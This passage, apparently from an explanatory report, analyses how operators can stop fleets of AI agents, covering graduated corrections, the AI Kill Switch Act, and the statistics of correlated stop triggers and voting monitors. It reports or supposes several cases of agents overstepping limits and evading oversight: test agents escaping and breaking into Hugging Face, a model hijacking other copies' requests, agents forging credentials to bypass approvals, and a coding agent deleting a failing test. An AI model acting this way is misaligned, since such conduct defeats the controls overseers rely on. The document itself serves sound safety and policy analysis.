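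But agents can be harder to contain than a faulty flight plan, which can't affect other plans once engineers set it aside. OpenAI's agents shared methods and drew one another into the attack on Hugging Face, so leaving most of them running during an investigation would have let the trouble spread. The rule that Ariane's sensors should keep sending their best estimate also makes no sense for an agent that is breaking into a server. This reply to the case against simultaneous stopping largely succeeds where agents can stop safely and their work can wait, as with the agents taking OpenAI's tests.

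It is a much weaker answer to the argument about continuous work. If both of Ariane's units had been faulty, the alarm would have been correct, but switching them off would still have doomed the rocket, which might have survived with poor data. An operator whose agents run something that cannot pause therefore needs a working fallback before it stops them all, even if it is certain of the danger.

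That fallback also has to differ enough from the agents that it won't fail for the same reason. Human staff usually do, but there may be too few of them. Another vendor's model can handle the workload, but it may be less independent than it looks. Danielsson and Uthemann note that even financial AI systems with different designs are often trained on similar data and built for the same goal, profit.

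## The case for stopping in proportion to the danger

A third group thinks operators have options between stopping the whole fleet and leaving it alone, which supporters and opponents of fleet-wide stops often overlook. An operator who suspects that agents are leaking data can cut off their internet access and leave them running. If one customer seems to be misusing the agents, the operator can close that customer's account. Staff can quickly reverse either step if the suspicion proves wrong.

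On this view, the strength of the evidence matters as well as the size of the danger. Suppose blocking agents from making payments would cost a company $10,000, stopping them completely would cost $1 million, and a suspected fault, if real, would cost $20 million. If either measure would prevent the loss, blocking payments is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above one in 2,000, while a complete stop is worthwhile only when the chance is above one in 20. So the company can act much sooner if it has a mild measure available. But this assumes the mild measure works, and critics doubt that it always will.

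### Five classes of measure

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues turned this idea into a plan for AI developers. They drew heavily on a list of safety controls by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, and added procedures from cybersecurity for deciding who acts, when they act, and what customers should do in the meantime. They sorted the measures into five classes.

| Class | Example | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
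| Limits on users | Block a customer who uses agents to break into accounts | Everyone else's agents |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | All agents, but more slowly |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter out dangerous outputs, or stop agents from setting their own sub-goals | All agents, with reduced abilities |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes work such as driving, or restrict access to outside tools | Agents doing permitted work |
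| Shutdown | Withdraw the model | Nothing, unless a fallback takes over |

A developer can combine these measures, for example by limiting agents' autonomy only in high-stakes work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for severe measures. They would leave some measures to human judgment and automate others, because a person may react too slowly to a fast failure.

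One of their invented cases shows how this might work. A company raises the number of hourly requests customers can send, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time. Some people then use the agents to destabilize a small country's government and to hunt for trade secrets about computer chips. The company keeps the model available but restores the old limit, then spends several months identifying the culprits before raising the limit again.

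The restored limit does not apply to customers the company had approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. O'Brien and colleagues call this an allowlist, which lets a developer keep serving safety-critical customers even if everyone else loses access. They also want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks beforehand and to write the requirement into their contracts.

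The allowlist addresses the harm that a shutdown itself can cause, which opponents of simultaneous stops also emphasize. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths or serious economic harm, and that this problem will grow as more customers depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. A company would find it much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals had used for a year.

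Milder measures could therefore make a company more willing to act. If its only option is to cut off every customer, it may wait for proof that comes too late. All five classes require the developer to control access to the model, so they are largely useless for models whose weights anyone can download.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The term "deployment corrections", which O'Brien and colleagues used as their title, reappeared in Congress three years later. Despite its name, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in the heading of its main section. The bill would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

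Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop a system from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The companies would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The department would only have to consider requiring the graduated framework, so it is weaker than the heading suggests. It would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk, and the response would depend on how severe and immediate the risk was. The options include slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu,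 the lead sponsor, lists the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but the bill lets the department decide whether to require it. Of the four abilities the bill does require, only suspending particular accounts or patterns of use is clearly narrower than stopping the whole system.

The protection for critical infrastructure is also weak. The department would have to consider the risk of disrupting it when writing the rules, but could still decide not to exempt hospitals or power companies. It would not have to consider this risk when issuing emergency orders. An order to a company must call for action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, with no mention of the harm the stop itself might do.

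The department could issue an order only after it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

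Only the second kind of incident requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the department could sometimes act before anyone did, for example after a model hid its actions from a monitor. The fourth kind is so broad that, read literally, it might include a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work appear finished. The department would therefore have a great deal of discretion, and much would depend on what it considered proportionate.

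A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as possible, and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights would at least make a mistaken shutdown reversible.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. The department would then have five days to decide, and the request would fail if it didn't answer. A company that used its full 48 hours could be shut down for a week without ever getting a reply. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Keeping the order in force is reasonable if the danger is real, because agents that could restart as soon as their owner objected would not be under much control. But a week is a long time to be shut down over a false alarm, given that the failure at NATS did most of its damage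 in a day.

The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would be about 14 times that amount. But a company that earned $30 billion a year from a model would take in about $82 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

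### Would the bill cover an escape from a test?

Lieu's press release presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, among other events. But the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted this exclusion.

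It isn't clear whether the exclusion would apply after an escape. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that a test ends when an agent escapes it. The developer could reply that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and that the agents were still trying to complete the test. The department's reading makes more sense, since the exclusion is presumably meant to let developers provoke bad behavior where it can't hurt anyone. But a developer facing penalties of $20 million a day would have good reason to contest it.

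The break-in might also fall outside the bill because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Even a model on sale might not be covered in its first year, because it would have earned nothing the year before, unless the department treated it as the same technology as its predecessor. The department could fix these problems itself, because the bill lets it redefine which companies and systems are covered. But it could not change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to clarify the exclusion for testing.

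The timing may explain the mismatch, since the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Congress could fix the exclusion by adding one sentence that ends it as soon as a system reaches anything outside the test.

### Other bills and the EU's stop requirement

In late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ended in January.

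Competing proposals include the revised FRONTIER Act, which would rely on independent organizations to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones, but would not set binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow emergency halting orders almost immediately, though most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. In the Senate, the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

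The Hugging Face incident, an escape from a test, also led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to push in August for new language in the FRONTIER Act on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The EU's AI Act deals more with how a system stops, and requires it to halt in a safe state. It also gives the stop button to the people who oversee the system, so a hospital's staff could stop their own system without affecting anyone else's. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent of the safe-state requirement, although its optional framework includes moving work to a backup.

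EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the requirement until December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Many agents, including most that answer customers' questions, probably won't count as high-risk.

### Accidents and adversaries

The right response may also depend on whether the AI system is trying to defeat it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between accidental and adversarial catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly.

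In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape control. For example, agents might compete for electricity or credit so quickly that they exhaust the supply before people can intervene. Breaking the connection between the agents ends the problem. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that act as soon as a measurement crosses a set limit, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. People can reset the breakers quickly once they understand what happened.

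In an adversarial case, a system works against human control and adapts to what people do. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation. Officials might begin by isolating the system, then cut network connections or computing power, and shut off the power as a last resort. Each step needs approval from a higher level and stays in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. If they lift it too early, the danger returns. OpenAI had a similar experience in July, when it restarted its tests after two days.

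The response to an accident can be automatic, while the response to an enemy should be deliberate, because the two differ in how much harm a mistake would do. A circuit breaker that trips needlessly may cause a short interruption, whereas shutting down power supplies could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests that officials take a measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause.

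But a slow escalation warns the adversary at every step. Gruetzemacher himself describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet spread to other computers. If officials begin with the mildest measure during that period, they may waste their best chance to stop it. This favors an early complete stop, which his framework allows in some cases. It puts measures that affect no more than one data center in the mildest of three classes, so stopping a whole fleet that runs in one data center would fall in that class.

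The division is hardest to use at the start of an incident, when people need it most. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell the two kinds apart at that stage. An accident can also become more adversarial, as when OpenAI's agents began by asking each other for a file and ended up breaking into another company.

His circuit breakers would not satisfy opponents of simultaneous stops either. He wants a compromised breaker to disconnect the system by default. That is safer if an attacker has tampered with the breaker, but it also means a broken breaker can stop a healthy fleet.

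### When a partial stop is not enough

To stop only the dangerous part of a fleet's work, an operator has to know which part is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with another invented case. One copy of a model, trying to design an antiviral drug, gets more computing power by replacing customers' requests to other copies with its own questions. Customers start getting answers unrelated to what they asked. About four hours after the trouble began, the developer's staff conclude that someone has hacked the service, and only later do they discover that the model itself was responsible. Blocking a suspected hacker's account would not have stopped it.

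An operator can partly avoid this problem by restricting every copy a little instead of stopping a few copies completely. If no agent can spend money or send data outside the company, many faults become less harmful, and the operator doesn't have to identify the fault first. A false alarm also does less damage, because the fleet keeps working. But the restriction has to hold even if the agents try to get around it. OpenAI's test agents found a way to get internet access they were not supposed to have.

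Going back to an earlier model may also be unsafe. Developers often train successive models on similar data with similar methods, so the old model may have the same defect. In the case of the hijacked requests, the developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked that model for the same behavior. The AI Kill Switch Act lists an earlier version as a possible replacement but doesn't require such a check.

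Exemptions may be the weakest part of the plan. When the developer first restricts access to the model that hijacks requests, approved customers keep using it, and about 15 percent of their requests still produce unrelated answers. An emergency service might be better off with no answer than with an answer to someone else's question. An allowlist spares essential customers an outage but leaves them exposed to a faulty agent, which can do the most harm in their kind of work.

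Attackers could exploit exemptions too. In a third hypothetical case, attackers use a leaked AI model to trick another company's model into revealing dangerous information, including how to make airborne rabies. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected but cuts off everyone, because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts. So two of the three cases that O'Brien and colleagues invented to explain graduated responses end in a complete shutdown.

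That suggests an exemption should be temporary, though the milder measures can still limit the damage while staff investigate. A power company might keep its agents running for the two hours it needs to bring in human operators, with a person approving each important action. An exemption with no end date would leave the agents in the most sensitive roles running for as long as the danger lasted.

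### One fleet and three levels of evidence

Suppose a company runs 6,000 agents on one model for 200 hospitals. The agents check stock, order drugs and bandages, and pay suppliers. One of them sends $30,000 to an unfamiliar bank account. It may have acted on a forged invoice, or the supplier may have changed banks.

The company pauses that agent. It also requires a person to approve any payment the other 5,999 make to a new account, because they might make the same mistake. If the payment turns out to be genuine, a few suppliers will have waited an extra day for their money. Stopping all 200 hospitals' orders on this evidence would be hard to justify.

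By Tuesday morning, staff have found 40 similar payments made for 25 hospitals over the past week. Every agent that made them was using a new version of the model, and agents on the old version made no such payments. This suggests that the update caused the problem, but it doesn't prove that the old version is safe, because those agents may never have seen a forged invoice. The company blocks all payments by agents and tests the old version on the suspicious invoices. If the old version passes, the company moves the hospitals back to it. Until then, a person approves each order, starting with the drugs that hospitals are about to run out of.

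On Tuesday afternoon, a monitor finds that agents on both versions have created their own login credentials and are using them to approve one another's orders. Hardly any more money has gone missing since the morning, but the company can no longer trust the approvals that were supposed to keep the agents safe. It should now stop every copy, including those serving hospitals that are short of drugs, and revoke all the credentials. Hospital staff will have to order urgent supplies by phone, which they can do only if the company and the hospitals have planned for it. The agents should stay off until someone understands how they got around the approvals.

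The evidence might not arrive in this order. If the forged credentials had been the first sign of trouble, starting with the milder measures would only have given the agents another day to act.

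## How correlation affects complete stops and mass false alarms

Supporters and opponents of fleet-wide stops both argue from the fact that copies of an agent behave alike. A simple model can show how much this similarity helps in a real danger, how much harm it does in a false alarm, and when the benefit outweighs the harm. The model's inputs are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

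### A fleet of 1,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with its own trigger that decides once an hour whether to stop it. If there is danger, the trigger fires with probability 0.99, so it misses one danger in 100. If there is none, it fires with probability 0.001, which gives each agent a false alarm about every six weeks. In practice the two rates are linked. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that a monitor set to flag trouble more readily also raises more false alarms.

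If the triggers err independently, a danger stops about 990 agents and leaves about ten running. The chance that all 1,000 stop is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, which is about 0.00004, or one danger in 23,000. This chance is so small because the fleet is large, and a fleet of ten agents with the same triggers would stop completely about nine times out of ten. In an hour without danger, one agent on average stops needlessly, and more than four rarely do.

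If the triggers always agree, the whole fleet stops in 99 out of 100 dangers and keeps running in the other. Needless stops still average one copy an hour, but they now happen as a halt of the whole fleet once every 1,000 hours.

Real fleets are probably in between, because their copies share some inputs but not others. Let c be the fraction of hours in which a single random draw determines the result for every trigger. In the remaining hours, each trigger errs independently. The chance of a complete stop in danger is then c × 0.99 + (1 − c) × 0.00004. c is also the correlation coefficient between any two triggers.

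| | Independent (c = 0) | Half the hours shared (c = 0.5) | Always agree (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger, every agent stops | 0.00004 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| In danger, no agent stops | Practically 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Without danger, every agent stops | Practically 0 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Without danger, no agent stops | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.999 |
| Without danger, average number stopped | 1 | 1 | 1 |

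The pattern holds much more widely than this one model. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), Esary, Proschan and Walkup studied equipment whose parts tend to work or fail together. They considered measures calculated from a set of random quantities that never fall when one of the quantities rises, and called the quantities "associated" if every two such measures have a covariance of zero or more. Roughly, the measures tend to be high together and low together. The three published the general theory in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967).

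When triggers are associated, the chance that all of them fire is at least as high as it would be if they were independent, and so is the chance that none of them fires. A shared cause of this sort therefore never reduces the chance of a complete stop, a total miss or a mass false halt.

Triggers are associated if they all respond in the same direction to whatever they share. For example, each might become more likely to fire as a log file looks stranger. The guarantee can fail if they respond in opposite directions, as when one monitor is more likely to fire on long messages and another on short ones. Copies with the same weights and instructions are unlikely to differ in that way unless someone designs them to.

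### When correlation is worth its cost

Correlation leaves the average number of stops unchanged but widens the spread around it. In the fleet of 1,000, the standard deviation of needless stops is one an hour when the triggers are independent and about 32 when they fully agree. If losses are proportional to the number of agents stopped, the wider spread doesn't change the average loss. Correlation raises the average loss if losses grow faster than the number of stopped agents, and lowers it if they grow more slowly.

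A stop-loss premium is the price of insurance that pays only for losses above some limit. In *Does positive dependence between individual risks increase stop-loss premiums?*, Denuit, Dhaene and Ribas proved that when risks tend to occur together, their total is "larger in convex order" than if they were independent. This means the average total is the same, but any cost that rises ever more steeply with the total is at least as high on average.

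A company's fallback works much like that limit. If staff can cover for 50 missing agents, only the stops beyond the fiftieth hurt customers. Independent triggers will almost never stop more than 50 agents by mistake in the same hour, so customers don't notice the false alarms. If the triggers always agree, each false alarm stops all 1,000 agents and leaves the work of 950 undone.

In a real danger, the losses can have the opposite shape. Suppose a single agent left running can do all the harm, for instance by publishing a stolen password, and let D be that harm. Let S be the loss from needlessly stopping the whole fleet. Suppose the loss from a partial stop is S times the square of the fraction stopped, so that stopping a tenth of the fleet loses a hundredth of S, because the other agents take over most of the work. Suppose also that danger arises in one hour out of 100,000, or about once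 in 11 years.

Over those 11 years, triggers that always agree cause about 100 needless halts of the whole fleet, at a cost of 100 S. Independent triggers stop as many agents needlessly, but a few at a time, so the total cost is about 0.2 S. When the danger comes, independent triggers almost certainly leave some agent running, and the company suffers the full harm D. Triggers that always agree prevent that harm 99 times out of 100. Correlation is therefore better if D is more than about 100 times S. If a needless halt of the whole fleet costs $1 million, for example, D has to be more than about $100 million.

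This calculation leaves out the service lost during justified stops. Including it would barely change the result, because almost the whole fleet stops in either case.

The threshold of 100 is essentially the number of false alarms for each real danger. If danger were ten times as common, D would only have to exceed 10 S. The threshold is the same for any value of c, because the benefit and the harm of correlation both rise in proportion to c. In this model, the company should therefore want triggers to agree as often as possible if correlation is worth having, and to be independent if it isn't.

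A milder measure lowers the threshold in proportion to the losses it causes. If cutting off every agent's internet access prevents the same harm as a complete stop with a hundredth of the losses, correlated triggers for the cutoff are worthwhile once D exceeds about S.

### How many agents does the harm need?

This result depends heavily on the assumption that one agent can do all the harm. If each agent left running instead steals from one customer, the harm is proportional to the number still running. That number averages ten whether the triggers are independent or always agree, so the expected harm is one-hundredth of D in both cases. Correlation then doesn't reduce the expected harm, but it still causes mass false halts.

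Suppose a danger requires at least 20 agents to overwhelm a target's defenses. Independent triggers leave that many running in only about one danger in 300, while triggers that always agree leave all 1,000 running in one danger in 100. Independent triggers are then safer in a real danger and also less disruptive when there is none. For this fleet, triggers that always agree give better protection only if 18 or fewer agents are enough to overwhelm the defenses.

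The attack on Hugging Face was probably closer to the case in which a few agents suffice, because the agents that survived the July 12 mass ending could carry on from the shared notes. A fleet that overcharges customers through a billing error is closer to the proportional case, because an agent that keeps running does no more harm than it would have if the others had kept running too.

Opponents of simultaneous stops can also point out that a danger may last longer than an hour. If independent triggers get another chance to detect it every hour, nearly all of the ten agents that kept running the first time will stop the second time. The whole fleet would be off within two hours in about 90 percent of dangers, and within three hours in 99.9 percent. So independence might only delay a complete stop, which is tolerable if the harm builds up slowly. But this works only if the misses are random,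 because a trigger that can't recognize the danger will miss it again an hour later.

### What is best for each agent may be worst for the fleet

Running more agents does not solve the problem of correlated errors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models fleets whose agents are built on the same general-purpose model, called a foundation model. As such a fleet grows, independent errors average out, but a shared shock still hits the same fraction of its agents.

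Nagaraj and Lee, of the Federal Reserve, conclude that the remedy is to limit dependence on any single foundation model beforehand, since monitoring can't remove the shared part of the risk. Their inputs are illustrative too. They study harm that agents do together, but stopping together is useful when the danger is real, so their conclusion applies best to false alarms.

A company may still end up with correlated agents by making sensible choices for each one. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar problem among banks. A bank makes itself safer by spreading its money over many kinds of investment, but if all banks spread their money in the same way, they are more likely to fail together. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid many failures at once may therefore want the banks to differ, even if that makes each one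 a little less safe.

For agents, the best available trigger is the equivalent of the safest investment. Suppose a company can either give every copy the same excellent trigger, which raises a false alarm once in 2,000 hours, or give the copies a variety of mediocre triggers, which misfire four times as often but independently of one another. The excellent trigger is clearly better for any single agent. But if the harm from an outage grows with the square of the fraction of copies stopped, false alarms from the mediocre triggers do about 80 times less harm.

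The comparison with banks covers mass false alarms but not complete stops, because nobody wants banks to fail together, whereas a real danger can require every agent to stop. Varied triggers would almost never stop the whole fleet, which matters if one agent left running can do the full harm. Beale and colleagues' work therefore supports the opponents' case most where a false alarm is the main worry. Varying only the thresholds of otherwise identical triggers would spread out false alarms from borderline inputs, but the least sensitive copies would also keep running through a borderline danger.

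### Sharing most causes is not enough

To estimate how often duplicated safety equipment fails together, engineers use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause, which make every component in the group fail at once. Beta is the fraction of failures that have a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call the model perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries.

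For a large fleet, this model predicts far fewer complete stops than the earlier one. Suppose half of each trigger's misses have a common cause, so beta is 0.5. In one danger in 200, the common cause silences every trigger. In the rest, each trigger still has its own chance of about 0.005 of missing the danger, and with 1,000 triggers, at least one almost always does. The whole fleet therefore stops in only about 0.6 percent of dangers, compared with 49.5 percent in the earlier model with c = 0.5, although the correlation between any two triggers is about 0.5 in both.

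The earlier model has hours in which the triggers share everything, so no agent can keep running while the others stop, but in the beta-factor model each trigger can always make errors of its own. A company that measured a high correlation between its triggers would therefore still not know whether they could stop the whole fleet. Stopping all 1,000 agents 99 times out of 100 would require each trigger to miss no more than about one danger in 100,000 on its own, even if common causes never kept all the triggers from firing.

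A mass false alarm doesn't need such close agreement. Rausand and Lundteigen also describe a model in which a shock reaches every component but disables each one only with a certain probability. The hidden halt messages that Biyani and colleagues tested had a similar effect, stopping Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26 of 32 runs. If a fleet of 1,000 agents responded to a false message at the same rate, about 810 would stop. Under the squared rule for service losses, the loss would be about two-thirds of the loss from stopping all 1,000.

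If the fleet responded to a real danger at the same rate, about 190 agents would keep running. If one agent were enough to do the full harm, the stop would achieve nothing. Copies whose decisions share most but not all of their causes can therefore carry much of the risk of mass false alarms without providing a complete stop. This is a serious problem with relying on safeguards inside the copies to stop the whole fleet, and it favors a stop that does not depend on 1,000 separate decisions.

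### Several monitors, one command

A trigger inside an agent both detects danger and stops the agent. A company can separate these functions by having a few independent monitors watch the whole fleet and vote on whether there is danger. If enough of them agree, a single command stops every agent. The shared command makes the agents stop together, while the monitors can still make separate mistakes.

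Suppose three monitors have the same error rates as before, and the fleet stops if at least two of them fire. The system misses a danger only if two or more monitors miss it, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.000003 an hour, which means a needless halt of the whole fleet about once in 38 years, compared with every six weeks for a single monitor.

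Giving each of the 1,000 agents three monitors of its own would do less. Even if all 3,000 monitors erred independently, the whole fleet would stop in only about 74 percent of dangers, because any of the 1,000 separate votes could still go wrong.

Error rates also depend on the voting rule. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that a group of sensors that needs fewer votes to act is less likely to miss a danger but more likely to act when there is none. The table gives the error rates for each rule, first with independent monitors and then with a tenth of each monitor's errors due to a common cause.

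| Votes needed to stop the fleet | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, a tenth shared | False alarms, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single monitor | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Any one of three | 0.000001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0028 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 0.0012 | 0.0001 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.000000001 | 0.028 | 0.0001 |

Of these rules, only requiring two votes out of three substantially reduces both kinds of error. But no voting rule can reduce misses below 0.001 or false alarms below 0.0001, the levels set by common causes. As Rausand and Lundteigen point out, the common-cause part of the beta-factor formula is the same however the components vote. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not help either, because the common cause would mislead them too.

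With these floors, the whole fleet would halt needlessly about every 13 months. That is much more often than once in 38 years, but still about a tenth as often as with a single monitor. If one agent can do the full harm, a voted command is better than independent triggers inside the copies once D exceeds about 10 S, compared with about 100 S for triggers that always agree.

### How independent can the monitors be?

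A common-cause share of one-tenth may be optimistic. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values from 1 to 10 percent for sensors, according to Rausand and Lundteigen. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, covering equipment such as shutdown valves and gas detectors. They proposed shares of 11 to 20 percent, where an industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent.

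In those failures, the equipment would not have worked when needed, so they are better evidence about misses than about false alarms. If the share were 20 percent, the floor for misses would double to 0.002, but voting would still be well worth having.

AI monitors may be much less independent than valves. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) put the common-cause share at about 46 percent for AI judges drawn from seven model families. At that level, voting would cut misses and false alarms by only about half, and D would have to exceed about 46 S. A company that wants the full benefit of a vote should probably include something other than a language model, such as a fixed limit on payments or a person who checks the alarm. A person takes time to check, so that option suits dangers that develop slowly.

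The common-cause share can also differ between misses and false alarms. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a valve with a stuck actuator, the part that moves it. The fault can keep the valve from closing when needed but can't make it close unnecessarily. Similarly, three AI monitors might all overlook an attack written in a language they read badly, but that weakness wouldn't cause false alarms. A company that has tested its monitors only for shared misses therefore knows little about its risk of a mass false halt. Designers could also use this difference to make triggers that agree more often when there is danger than when there is none.

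Voting can't prevent every false alarm. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish a sensor that mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire from one that correctly detects a flame from a welder's torch. Sunlight may trigger only some types of sensor, but every type can correctly detect the torch and shut down the plant unnecessarily. A planned security drill could have the same effect on a fleet of agents, since every monitor would correctly report an attack. The remedy is to tell the system about the drill in advance, because additional monitors would report the same attack.

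### When voting makes things worse

The calculation so far assumes that the three monitors are equally good. Suppose instead that one misses 1 danger in 1,000, while the others miss 5 and 10 percent. The two weaker monitors outvote the best one whenever both are wrong, so the group misses about 1 danger in 200, which is about five times as many as the best monitor would miss alone.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which three AI models read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard warnings for each substance. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 87, and the weakest failed in 30 of 90. When the models voted on each warning, the combined answer was wrong in one run of 90. Voting protected the system from the weakest model's errors but was no better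 than using the best model alone.

The 90 runs covered only nine substances, ten times each, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate tests would be. The models were also reading documents, which is easier than judging whether an agent has become dangerous. Voting is still useful because a company may not know before a test which of its models is best, and a vote keeps it from relying entirely on the wrong one.

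Tunctürk and colleagues also allowed for faults in the software that counts the votes, which most calculations of this kind treat as perfect. If V is the chance that the counter fails and G is the chance that the group of models gives the wrong answer, the whole system fails with probability V + (1 − V) × G. Adding more models can't bring that probability below V. In their system, a counter that failed 5 percent of the time would have erased most of voting's advantage over the middle model.

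The same formula applies to a command that stops a fleet. If the counter fails to pass on one justified stop in 100, the system will miss about 1.1 percent of dangers even with the two-of-three vote, slightly more than a single monitor connected directly to the stop command. A faulty counter could also order stops by mistake. If it did so once in 1,000 hours, needless halts would be back to one every six weeks, however carefully the company had chosen its monitors. It therefore makes sense to keep the counter much simpler than the monitors and to test it separately, with false votes as well as missing ones.

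## How much an alarm tells, and whether many alarms tell more

Someone has to decide what an alarm means, however a company arranges its monitors. Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if the danger is rare enough. Many alarms provide little more evidence than one if they all have the same cause.

### One alarm and a rare danger

Suppose a fleet is in danger on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Its monitor raises an alarm on 99 percent of dangerous days (the hit rate) and on one safe day in 1,000 (the false-alarm rate). About 100 of every million days would be dangerous, and the monitor would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, so a single alarm means about a 9 percent chance of danger.

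Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

odds of danger after the alarm = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds of danger before the alarm are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by 0.99/0.001, or 990, gives odds of about 1 to 10 after the alarm. Danger is now about 900 times as likely as before, but it was so unlikely to begin with that the alarm is probably false.

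The same alarm is more likely to be correct in a riskier setting. If the fleet runs an untested model with internet access and is in danger on one day in 100, an alarm means a 91 percent chance of danger. If danger comes on one day in 1,000, the chance is about 50 percent. Operators can measure a monitor's accuracy in tests, but they have few ways to measure how often serious danger arises, because it has happened so rarely. Experts who agree about the monitor's accuracy can therefore disagree about whether to stop the fleet.

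### What more alarms add

Suppose a second monitor, just as accurate, also raises an alarm. If the two monitors err independently, the odds of danger rise by another factor of 990, and the chance is about 99 percent. If the second monitor is a perfect copy that reads the same input, it fires whenever the original does, and the chance stays at 9 percent.

Most pairs of monitors fall in between. Let r be the correlation between their errors. As in the earlier model of a fleet of 1,000 agents, a single random draw determines both results on a fraction r of days, and the monitors err independently on the rest. The probability that both raise a false alarm on a safe day is then r × 0.001 + (1 − r) × 0.001².

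If r is 0.1, both monitors give a false alarm on about one safe day in 10,000, which is about as often as the danger itself occurs. Two alarms therefore mean only an even chance of danger. A third alarm with the same correlation adds practically nothing, because almost all double false alarms have a shared cause that would set off the third monitor too.

A common shortcut estimates how many independent alarms a group of correlated ones is worth:

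effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of alarms. With r = 0.2, 1,000 alarms count as about five. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so a million alarms would also count as about five.

The formula comes from averaging. If n measurements are equally precise and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is the variance of one measurement times (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent measurements, that factor is 1/m. Setting the two factors equal and solving for m gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

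| Correlation between errors (r) | Chance of danger after two alarms | 1,000 alarms count as about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 49% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2 |
| 1 | 9% | 1 |

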